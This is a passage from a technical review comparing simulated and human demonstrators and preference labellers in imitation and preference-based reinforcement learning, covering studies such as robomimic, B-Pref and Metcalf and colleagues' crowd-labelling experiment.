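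The usual demonstrator in locomotion tasks is a trained policy, a neural network that has learned the task by reinforcement learning on the benchmark reward. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reinforcement learning may find strategies that a person would not demonstrate. Trained policies also exist only for tasks that reinforcement learning can already solve. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had people demonstrate five simulated robot-arm tasks. A strong reinforcement learning algorithm solved only the two easiest, lifting a cube and moving a can, even after a lot of tuning.

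A planner with a built-in bias makes the same kind of mistake every time. For example, it might ignore everything more than a few steps ahead or use an incorrect model of how the environment works.

A half-trained policy is a copy of the network saved before training has finished. Mandlekar and colleagues saved copies throughout training and recorded 300 attempts from each, which gave them a mixture of good and bad behaviour. Half-trained policies also tend to repeat their mistakes, because they act on wrong estimates. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this distinction precise. In its simplest setting, a demonstrator who is still learning picks action $a$ at time $t$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R_t(a))$, where $\hat R_t$ is the demonstrator's current estimate of the true reward $R^*$. The estimates improve in the sense that

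$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat R_t - R^* \rVert_\infty \le f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the average error is at most 0.1 over the first 100 steps and at most 0.01 over the first 10,000. The ordinary Boltzmann formula has no such estimate. It describes someone who knows the true values but doesn't always act on them.

People's apparent mistakes can also come from uncertainty. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), 40 non-experts each steered a robot arm to pick up a jar and pour topping on ice cream. Thirty-four succeeded, in many different ways. Fourteen shook the jar slightly to check the grip, and 17 poured a little topping first to check the aim. A planner with perfect information would do neither, but both are sensible for a person who is unsure. The paper concludes that half-trained policies, or perfect demonstrations with added noise, are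 poor approximations of people.

### Testing a learner on its own assumption

If a program generates demonstrations from the same equation that the learner uses to interpret them, the learner's success shows that the algorithm works, but not that the equation describes people. This circularity problem applies to much of the evidence in the earlier sections, including QVIRL's well-calibrated intervals.

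The corridor shows what such a test can miss. Suppose the goal is worth $\theta = 10$, and a person with $\beta = 1$ is distracted on 20% of trips and then picks a destination by coin toss. On the other trips they almost always go to the goal, so about 90% of all trips end there. A learner that assumes the plain Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ solves

$$0.81\,\theta - 1 = \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$$

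and gets $\theta \approx 3.9$. More demonstrations only make it surer of this number. If a soft-optimal planner with $\beta = 1$ had supplied the data, the same learner would have approached 10 given enough trips, and the test would have looked like a success.

The problem is less obvious when the demonstrator is a trained policy, because nobody specifies its choice probabilities directly. But soft actor-critic, a common training algorithm, maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The optimal policy for that objective is given by the soft Bellman equations, and maximum-entropy inference assumes that the demonstrator follows this same policy.

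Letting the learner choose between several human models helps only if one of them is roughly right. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019), a robot has to infer the maximum length at which a person counts a screw as short. The person points at one short screw per round. Some people choose a screw close to the limit, while others choose any short screw. Across 100,000 simulated users, a robot that inferred both the limit and the person's strategy made fewer sorting errors than one that assumed a fixed strategy. It still did better over time when 90% of users followed one strategy and the robot initially assigned equal probability to both. But every simulated user followed one of the robot's two candidate strategies, whereas a real person might follow neither and point at whichever short screw is nearest.

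Demonstrations alone also cannot settle which human model is right, because many pairs of a reward function and a human model explain the same behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a network on behaviour whose true reward is known. The network predicts rewards directly from behaviour, without a human model, and scores close to the maximum on an existing gridworld benchmark of flawed demonstrators. The method requires new demonstrators to behave like those in the training data, so a network trained on simulated demonstrators could still misread people. The researchers would need to collect data from people who had been told what to pursue.

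### Orsini's comparison

Orsini and colleagues tested whether conclusions drawn from simulated demonstrators also hold for human ones. They trained more than 500,000 agents by adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes GAIL and AIRL, and randomly varied more than 50 design choices. Each of their ten tasks pairs an environment with a demonstrator. Five are locomotion tasks with demonstrations from soft actor-critic agents. Three use the Adroit hand, and a trained policy demonstrates turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail. The last two repeat the door and hammer tasks with human demonstrations. They left out the human pen data because it consisted of one very long recording. Each task had 11 demonstrations.

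The score is the agent's average true return over ten evaluations spread through training, so an agent gets credit for learning quickly as well as for finishing well. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. Orsini and colleagues compared options, such as two reward formulas, by the 95th percentile of the scores with each option, which is roughly the best score one would expect from trying 13 random settings of everything else.

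| Design choice | Demonstrations from trained policies | Demonstrations from people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | AIRL best, once corrected for episode length | GAIL best |
| What the discriminator sees | Usually better with states and actions | Better with states only |
| Regularisation | Needed only in the harder tasks | Helps more |
| Best regulariser | Spectral normalisation, or close to it | PUGAIL |
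| Discriminator network | Size matters little unless very small | Smaller, with a lower learning rate |

Regularisation is any technique that keeps a network from memorising its training data. Spectral normalisation limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. PUGAIL trains the discriminator on the assumption that some of the agent's steps are already as good as the demonstrator's.

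People's demonstrations seem to contain more quirks for a discriminator to memorise, which would explain why small networks and strong regularisation help. Orsini and colleagues give the example of a person who stops to think. At that moment the recording contains many steps of doing nothing and one of doing the right thing. People may also act on what happened earlier, not only on the current state.

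The other differences may come from the length of the recordings. People decided when the task was finished, and some took more than 200 steps, while the agent always acts for exactly 200. The agent may therefore have to make the same movement at a different speed, in which case the person's positions are still a good guide but their actions are not.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that the mismatch also favours the GAIL formula. With an ideal discriminator, the two formulas make the agent minimise different measures of the distance between its behaviour and the demonstrator's. If the agent spends 10% of its time in states the demonstrator never visits and otherwise matches perfectly, AIRL's measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is infinite, while GAIL's, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is about 0.04 out of a maximum of 0.69. The GAIL reward also never falls below 0, while the AIRL reward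 has no lower limit. An agent that has opened the door and has 50 steps left is in a situation where every person had already stopped, so AIRL could penalise it heavily for something it can't avoid.

Orsini and colleagues conclude from this comparison that demonstrations from trained policies are a poor substitute for human ones, though they concede that two environments are too few for general conclusions. Both environments also use the same simulated hand. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of human behavior from the effect of when recordings stop. The trained policies acted under the 200-step rule and the people didn't, so irregular stopping alone might account for part of the difference in the table. Cutting the trained policies' recordings short at irregular times would show how much.

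The scoring is another reason for doubt. The benchmark reward for the door task is highest when the door is fully open, but people may have stopped slightly before that. Some of the human hammer recordings have such low returns that Orsini and colleagues suspect the person failed. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) also reports that several imitation methods earned high returns on both the door and hammer tasks by using unrealistic actions that exploit bugs in the simulator.

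### Operators of differing skill

Mandlekar and colleagues' study, known as robomimic after its software, compares demonstrations by programs with demonstrations by people of known skill. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each simulated task. Six others (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) gave 50 each on most of the tasks. All seven controlled the arm remotely.

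The table shows how often three kinds of learner then managed to move a can from one bin to another. Plain cloning uses only the current state, while cloning with memory also uses recent states. BCQ is a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from recordings and a success signal, without acting in the environment.

| Source of the demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
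| Policies saved throughout training | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| One experienced operator | 95.3% | 100.0% | 88.7% |
| Six operators of mixed skill | 86.0% | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| The two best of the six | 83.3% | 99.3% | 62.0% |
| The two worst of the six | 56.7% | 92.0% | 29.3% |

BCQ beats both kinds of cloning on the machine-made data but loses to both on all the human data, so a researcher who tested only on machine-made data would pick the wrong algorithm for human data. The reason may be that BCQ is designed to learn from a mixture of success and failure, and the saved policies often fail while the operators mostly succeed. Mandlekar and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by having one operator move the can correctly 100 times and deliberately throw it outside the bin 100 times. BCQ still did worse on this data, succeeding in 44.7% of attempts compared with 64.0% for plain cloning.

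Memory raised success by only about four or five percentage points on the machine-generated data. It added 35 points on data from the two least skilled operators, and raised success from 17% to 71% on data from the experienced operator in a long two-armed task. This fits the idea that people's actions depend on more than the current state. But the machine-generated data cover only the two simplest tasks, so task length may explain part of the difference.

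Clumsy demonstrations can still be useful. In a task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations from the two least skilled operators to 100 from the two best. The success rate fell from 59% to 47% for plain behavioral cloning but rose from 66% to 73% for cloning with memory.

### Demonstrating in order to teach

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, compare doing a task with showing it. (This is not the Ho who developed GAIL.) Their model of a teacher starts with an observer who applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann model. The teacher then favours trajectories that lead this observer to the right answer:

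$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid \xi)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\xi'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid \xi')^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative ones.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on grass as well as pavement. A person who is simply going somewhere picks grass or pavement with equal probability if grass is allowed, and keeps to the pavement if it is forbidden. An observer who considers both cases equally likely at first will be certain that grass is allowed after seeing the person walk on it, but will give "allowed" a probability of 1/3 after seeing them on the pavement. With $\alpha = 1$, a teacher who wants to convey that grass is allowed therefore walks on it with probability $1/(1 + 1/3) = 75\%$. With $\alpha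 = 2$, the probability is 90%.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), and they told participants which were safe. Half played only for points. The others also earned the points a second person would score on a new grid after watching them. After exclusions, 58 participants remained.

People who were teaching crossed more kinds of safe tile and often stepped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were only playing. Both groups won about the same number of points, but a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed everyone was simply doing the task, recovered the true reward better from the teachers' demonstrations.

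Ho and colleagues helped the algorithm by letting it assign a positive reward only to the goal tile. Without that limit, it might have inferred from all the stepping back and forth that the coloured tiles were worth visiting.

One might expect a learner to do better still if it knows that it is being taught. Milli and Dragan prove that this is so in theory. Let $H_0$ be a person who simply does the task and $H_1$ one who teaches. Let $R_0$ be the learner that is best for $H_0$, and $R_1$ the learner that is best for $H_1$. If $A_{ij}$ is the accuracy of the reward that learner $R_j$ infers from person $H_i$, then

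$$A_{11} \ge A_{10} \ge A_{00} \ge A_{01}.$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each learner is the best one for the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because the teacher chooses demonstrations that suit $R_0$ at least as well as ordinary ones do. So wrongly assuming a teacher is at least as harmful as failing to notice one. In the grass example, suppose the grass is allowed and someone takes the pavement by chance. A learner that assumes ordinary behaviour gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3, while one that assumes a strongly motivated teacher gives it a probability close to 1.

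Milli and Dragan tested both learners on the tile data from Ho and colleagues' experiment. As predicted, the learner that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were only playing than the ordinary learner did with people who were teaching. But the ordinary learner also did slightly better than the learner that expected teaching when people were teaching, though not significantly. This contradicts the first inequality, so real teachers must differ from $H_1$, even though the model had been tuned to these same demonstrations. Simulated teachers who followed $H_1$ could not have produced this result except by chance.

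Part of the reason seems to be that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the learner that relies more on teaching. However, estimating a separate degree of teaching for each person made no difference. Milli and Dragan also show that a human model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward. This can happen if the model gets better at predicting the many moves that reveal nothing about the reward but worse at predicting the few that reveal something.

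### Comparisons from 2024 onwards

More recent comparisons differ on how much the source of the demonstrations matters. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) fine-tunes a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. The model succeeded in 97.7% of attempts after training on human demonstrations, but in only 56.7% after training on the same number of synthetic ones produced with guidance from a language model, even though the synthetic set contained only successful attempts. The human and synthetic demonstrations differed in how the arm moved, but they were about equally varied in the one set of tasks for which the paper compares variety.

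Synthetic demonstrations work better when they are adapted from human ones. *Physical AI* describes MimicGen, a 2023 system that turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by fitting them to new scenes, objects and robot arms. Policies trained on the generated demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on additional human demonstrations. Adapted demonstrations may work because they keep people's habits as well as their skill.

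In two other studies, the method that performed best with simulated demonstrators also performed best with human ones. In *"Give Me an Example Like This"*, Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask for demonstrations from the starting positions where it was least certain. In three navigation tasks with a simulated expert, it reached expert level over 50% faster than four other methods, and it kept a significant lead in a pilot study with 18 people. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats one experiment with a person, who had to keep a ball away from walls while a partner pulled on it. The agents took 123,000 steps to overtake the policy that only imitated the demonstrations, compared with 117,000 when a program gave the demonstrations. Two other methods needed nearly 300,000 steps with the person's demonstrations.

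These two results don't contradict Orsini and colleagues' findings. In both studies, the demonstrations gave the agent a head start, and ordinary reinforcement learning could then correct what the agent had learned from them. In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from the demonstrations, so a person's quirks can become part of the agent's objective.

### A lower score or a wrong reward

Most of these comparisons measure how well a trained policy performs. Policy performance is a poor guide to whether an inferred reward is right, because the same feature of human data can affect the two very differently.

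Suppose the person who stops to think always stands still for four steps at one square before walking on. A clone learns to leave the square with probability 20% at each step, so it waits about as long as the person did and loses little reward. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that standing still is worth $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ more than walking on. An agent that always takes the action with the higher inferred value then never leaves the square.

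Random slips have the opposite effect. If a clumsy operator in the corridor means to reach the goal but gets there on only six trips out of ten, a clone also fails on four trips out of ten. Inverse reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ gives $\theta \approx 1.73$, compared with 2.95 for the person who got there eight times. A planner using the lower estimate still heads for the goal every time in this corridor, but it can fail to do so on a new map. If the goal is seven steps away instead of three, it is worth 1.57 at the start under the higher estimate and 0.92 under the lower one, so a planner using the lower estimate goes to the waypoint, which is worth 1.

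When a human demonstrator stops opening a door because it is already open wide enough for them, a learner that assigns no value to opening it further has inferred their reward correctly. The agent may still score lower on a benchmark that rewards opening the door fully.

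## Simulated and human comparison labels

Comparisons are easier to simulate than demonstrations, because a program can compare two clips by adding up the benchmark reward in each and picking the larger total, whereas it has to be able to do a task to demonstrate it. Researchers call a program that compares clips this way an oracle, or a perfect synthetic labeller. Its labels are always consistent, and Metcalf and colleagues note that most research on learning from comparisons relies on it. The circularity problem is especially plain here, because the same reward function is used to label the comparisons and to score the agent at the end.

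### One perfect labeller and five imperfect ones

The 2021 benchmark *B-Pref* contains the perfect labeller and five others that each depart from it in one way. A single program produces all six. Given two clips of $H$ steps, it works as follows:

1. If both clips have a total reward below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie.
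3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, using the probability below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses its answer.

The probability in step 3 is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\big)}.$$

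This model adds an adjustable rationality coefficient $\beta$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ to the Bradley-Terry model. An infinite $\beta$ gives the perfect labeller. The discount is applied backwards from the end of the clip, so a $\gamma$ below 1 describes a labeller who gives more weight to what they saw last.

The researchers tested two learners, PEBBLE and a rebuilt version of the 2017 method, on two locomotion tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each.

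| Labeller | Setting | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, no errors | Fairly good results |
| Random choice | $\beta = 1$ | Often poor results |
| Mistakes | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Often poor results |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Not discussed in the paper's analysis |
| Skips questions | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Better than the perfect labeller on the four-legged walker |
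| Declares ties | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Better than the perfect labeller on the four-legged walker |

Clips in the locomotion tasks last 50 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps get about 65% of the total weight, and the first step gets less than 1% of the last step's weight. The two thresholds each equal a tenth of the agent's current average reward over 50 steps, so they rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 20 points per 50 steps, and the labeller declares a tie when two clips differ by less than 2 points.

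A labeller that can declare a tie can teach a reward network more than one that always picks the better clip, probably because a correct choice doesn't show how much better that clip is. The perfect labeller gives the same label when the clips are worth 20.1 and 20 as when they are worth 40 and 5, so training pushes the predicted totals apart in both cases. A tie label pulls the first pair's predicted totals together, which is much closer to the truth.

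The result for random choice is more surprising. Both learners assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$. Only the random-choice labeller follows this model exactly, yet the learners did worse with it than with the perfect labeller. Evidently, when the number of answers is limited, a labeller who is more reliable than the learner expects can be better than one the learner models correctly. Random choice is most harmful for close pairs, such as clips with totals of 2.5 and 2, where the labeller picks the worse clip 38% of the time. An agent that hasn't learned much yet produces many such pairs.

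Larger rewards have the same effect as a larger $\beta$, so a labeller with $\beta = 1$ is much more accurate in some tasks than in others.

The labeller who makes mistakes reverses one answer in ten. Label smoothing, a common precaution, treats every answer as 95% certain instead of 100%, similar to the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues built into their system. In *B-Pref*, label smoothing made little difference on the two-legged walker with 500 answers.

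*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, concludes from these experiments that both methods perform well only when the labeller makes no errors. This is fair for wrong answers, but a perfect labeller also never declares a tie or skips a comparison, and ties and skips helped on the hardest locomotion task.

### Mistakes that depend on the clips

The mistake-maker in *B-Pref* is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. People are probably not like that. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant $\epsilon$ with a function $N(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$, which gives the probability of a reversed answer for each particular pair:

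$$P_{\text{noisy}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = P_{\text{true}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)\,(1 - N) + P_{\text{true}}(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\,N.$$

They tried several versions of $N$. In one, the labeller errs on pairs of similar clips. In another, errors depend on how strongly the robot drives its joints in each clip, since jerky movement is hard to judge. A third puts errors on pairs for which the reward network predicts nearly equal total rewards, on the theory that pairs that are hard for the network are often hard for people too. Hybrid versions combine two of these.

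The main experiments used *RIME* (2024) as the learner, a method designed to detect wrong answers. It compares each answer with the reward network's prediction and flags as suspect those that disagree strongly. If the network gives clip A a 95% chance of being preferred and the labeller picks B, the cross-entropy loss for that answer is 3.0, which stands out. If the network gives A only a 52% chance, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.73 and a right one 0.65, which are too close to tell apart.

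The table shows the average final return, out of a maximum of 1,000, when 10% or 30% of the answers are wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Four-legged, 10% | Four-legged, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| According to joint torques | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
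| Pairs the network is unsure about | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Similar clips and unsure pairs | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |

On the cheetah, errors on uncertain pairs do far more harm than random ones. When 40% of answers are wrong, the return falls to 2, compared with 309 for random errors. On the two-legged walker, most kinds of patterned error do less harm than random ones when 30% of answers are wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that mistakes about similar clips matter less because similar clips tend to deserve similar rewards, and that errors tied to large torques have a pattern that *RIME* can detect.

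At the 10% level, they report that patterned errors were harder to handle than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and error type (83%), including one where the difference was only 568 against 575. Each figure averages five runs, and the standard deviations are often above 100, so many of the 20 differences could be chance. The cheetah's collapse in performance at the higher error rates is too large to be chance.

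Uncertain pairs are also a problem because learners often select them for labelling. *B-Pref* found that selecting such pairs gave the best results on the four-legged walker, even though the labeller that declares ties then gave fewer clear answers. If people make most of their mistakes on the same pairs, this selection rule will result in them being asked the questions they answer least accurately.

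Li and colleagues also compared *RIME* with three methods that don't look for errors, including PEBBLE. *RIME* failed to come first in 94% of the tests on the cheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. Four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so *RIME* did better than that on the walker and the four-legged robot and very badly on the cheetah, though Li and colleagues take the results as evidence against it. SURF, the method that often did worst, uses its own reward network to label additional pairs, which may multiply any errors the network has already learned.

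In a last experiment, vision-language models answered the comparisons by looking at images. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest model got 45.8% of the answers wrong, which is close to chance. The agent trained on its answers still reached a return of −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors ended at −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike. The largest model got only 0.8% wrong, and at that rate the agent trained with random errors did slightly better (−23) than the one trained on the model's answers (−46). In a robot football task, even the largest model got 30% of the answers wrong, and no agent learned to score. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so the exact returns mean little, but the difference at 45.8% still illustrates that the error rate alone is a poor guide to how well an agent will learn.

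They consider the models' mistakes similar to people's but leave human studies to future work, so nobody yet knows which version of $N$, if any, describes a person.

### Seven hundred answers from contractors

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the first large comparison of human and synthetic labels. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human labels and compared them with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones. On every task except Ant, 700 human labels taught the agent about as much as 350 to 700 synthetic labels, depending on the task. On Ant, which uses a four-legged robot, the human labels did better than the synthetic ones.

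These estimates are weakly supported because each human curve is a single run, while each synthetic curve averages five, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs. The labellers also differed between tasks. A researcher labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, while contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm labelled the rest. On the hopper, one contractor did not follow the usual schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

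In Atari games, 5,500 human answers often trained agents about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues list three possible reasons why the human answers were less effective: errors, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and the uneven pace of human work. An uneven pace can hurt training even when the contractors judge well. If a contractor answers 500 questions in one sitting, all the clips come from the same stage of training, so the reward network learns a lot about a small range of behaviour. A synthetic labeller that answers on a regular schedule avoids this problem.

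The results for Qbert and Enduro were far from the average. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because one- to two-second clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, the agent did better with human labels than with the game's own score. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so it earns few points to learn from. Human labellers gave it credit for getting closer to the car ahead, which a synthetic labeller that counts only points can't do.

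### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf and colleagues designed a much more thorough test in 2024. They used the two-legged walker from the DeepMind suite and three tasks: standing, walking and running. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. For every round, fifty people judged each of 200 pairs, and the most common answer became the pair's label. The researchers discarded pairs whose most common answer was "cannot tell", and used 100 of the rest. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

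Each cell in the table gives the score for human labels first and the score for synthetic labels second. The score is the agent's return on the benchmark reward divided by the return of soft actor-critic trained directly on that reward. For the first column, the researchers trained separate agents for 20,000 steps after a single round of labels.

| Task | After one round | Full run, up to the last round | Full run, after the last round |
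|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The first round allows the cleanest comparison because the people and the program judged identical clips. The agent had only explored by then, and its movements were mostly shapeless. People's labels led to better agents than the program's synthetic labels in all three tasks, even though the two sets of labels matched only 71% of the time for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

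Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The crowd often reported no difference between two clips of a robot flailing on the ground, while the program never declared a tie. This agrees with what *B-Pref* found on the four-legged walker. After so little training, however, even an agent that learns from the true reward is probably still bad at running, so the score of 1.01 may just mean that both agents are equally bad.

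From the second round onwards, the agents trained on human labels and those trained on synthetic labels produced different clips, so the human and synthetic labellers were comparing different behaviour. The agents' scores stayed close until the labelling stopped. After that, the agents trained on synthetic labels scored higher, with the largest gap in standing.

Metcalf and colleagues' explanation is that people can no longer steer the agent once its behaviour is close to the goal, because the remaining differences are too subtle. Their other measurements only partly fit this explanation. In walking, people's labels matched the program's less often in the last two rounds, but in standing and running the match improved slightly. People also agreed with each other more as training went on, whereas one would expect their answers to scatter if the late questions had been too hard. Fleiss' kappa,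 a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

The standing results suggest another explanation. By the later rounds, the crowd agreed strongly on most of the standing clips, yet over the whole run its labels matched the benchmark less on standing than on the other two tasks. People may have had a firm idea of what standing looks like that differs from the benchmark's, which requires a certain height and an upright torso. An agent that meets the crowd's standard perfectly could then score 0.61. This conjecture would explain why the gap is largest in the easiest task.

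The timing of the gap matters too. No new labels arrived after step 190,000, so both kinds of agent trained for another 310,000 steps on a reward function that nobody was correcting. The reward functions learned from people seem to have been affected more, and Metcalf and colleagues say that they generalised worse to unseen behaviour. It would help to know what happens when people keep labelling until training ends.

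They also tested whether keeping only the labels on which people agree improves training. After one round, agents trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 in standing and 0.56 in walking, while agents trained on 100 random pairs scored 0.66 and 0.87. High agreement did slightly better only in running, at 1.08 against 1.01. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results in every task. Discarding all the pairs on which people disagree apparently removes useful information along with the noise, including the near-ties that seem to have helped.

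### Recorded behaviour and a real robot

Some learners, like BCQ, train on a fixed set of recordings, so researchers can collect human comparisons once and reuse them. Kim and others published a set of these comparisons, with at most 500 per task, in 2023 with *Preference Transformer*, a paper on modelling people's preferences with a transformer network.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use recordings of this kind so that they need very few labels. They count Uni-RLHF, a 2024 platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, among the projects that needed thousands. Their method, VOTP, starts from ten labelled pairs. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, and an algorithm matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones so that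 the total distance between matched clips is as small as possible. If one clip in a new pair mostly matches clips that the labeller preferred and the other mostly matches rejected clips, VOTP labels the first clip as preferred. The reward network then learns from both the original and generated labels.

The simulated tests all use synthetic labels, except those on one set of recordings of the one-legged hopper, taken from a half-trained agent. Luu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used the human labels from 2023 there because synthetic labels were ineffective for every method, even in large numbers. With ten human labels, VOTP scored 91.1, compared with 36.5 for a learner that used only the ten labelled pairs and 87.5 for one trained on the benchmark reward.

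If the footnote is right, people succeed here and the perfect labeller fails by its own standard. Luu and colleagues don't say why, but it may have to do with falling. A hopper that lunges forward earns a lot of reward for speed in the second before it topples over, so a program that adds up the reward within the clip will rate the lunge higher than a cautious hop. A person can see that the hopper is about to fall. As with the speeding car and the brick wall, this is what one would expect if people judge segment regret.

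Luu and colleagues report a score of 91.3 on these recordings for a reference learner that gets synthetic labels for all the pairs VOTP has to label itself. That score is hard to reconcile with their footnote. Either synthetic labels do work on these recordings, or the reference learner got its labels from a different source in this case.

The VOTP experiments also included a real robot arm. A person compared 5 pairs of clips for lifting a toy banana and 10 pairs for opening a drawer. VOTP then lifted the banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened the drawer in 7 of 10, while the learner without generated labels succeeded in 5 of 10 on each task. Differences of two or three successes in ten attempts can easily arise by chance. The experiment also had no synthetic labeller to compare with the person, because the real tasks had no benchmark reward.

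With so few labels, each person's quirks matter more. In the locomotion tasks, VOTP spreads ten answers over as many as 10,000 pairs, so a single careless answer can produce hundreds of wrong labels, all on clips that look alike. Li and colleagues found such patterned errors hard to detect.

### Ratings from people

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask people to rate one clip at a time, for instance as bad, neutral or good. A rater can say that two clips are both terrible, whereas someone comparing them can only call them equal. Ratings also rank every pair of clips from different classes, so 30 ratings split evenly among three classes rank 300 pairs.

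Their method, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the return the reward network predicts, and compares these ranks with the ratings:

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of classes, $c(\tau_i)$ is the person's rating of clip $\tau_i$, counted from 0, and $\hat R(\tau_i)$ is its predicted rank. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. R4 smooths the ranks slightly so that small changes in the reward network change the loss. An earlier method for learning from ratings pulls the predicted returns of all clips in a class towards the same value, whereas R4 only trains them to put the classes in the right order.

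Kharyal and colleagues prove that their loss keeps every reward function that is consistent with the ratings and rules out all others. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes and that each rating class covers a fixed range of returns. Real raters tend to change their standards. For example, a stumble that looks good in the first minutes of training looks bad once the agent can walk. In the version of R4 that collects ratings during training, the classes can therefore merge and split over time. Comparisons are less affected, because a change in standards applies to both clips in a pair.

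R4 did as well as or better than earlier methods with simulated ratings. Kharyal and colleagues also had people rate clips for two robot tasks, and R4 again beat the earlier rating method, although the results differed considerably between participants. A simulated rater with a fixed reward function can't produce this variation, and a majority vote like the one Metcalf and colleagues used would hide it. Participants said that the ratings took little mental effort.

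### Whether synthetic labels are good enough

The case for synthetic labels is that human labels have never proved wildly different from them. In the 2017 robot tasks, human labels were at least half as useful as synthetic ones. In 2024, the two kinds of label led to almost the same scores for as long as the labelling lasted. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that researchers can justifiably use synthetic labels to develop methods and test their components, but that conclusions about an agent's final performance may not hold when people provide the labels.

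One reason to doubt even this careful verdict is that the score comes from the benchmark reward, which is also the synthetic labeller's only criterion. A person who wants something slightly different loses points for every answer that reflects it, however sensible, so the comparison is biased towards the synthetic labeller. This bias makes the human wins in Ant and Enduro more convincing. When people lose, as in standing, the score doesn't show whether they taught badly or had a different goal.

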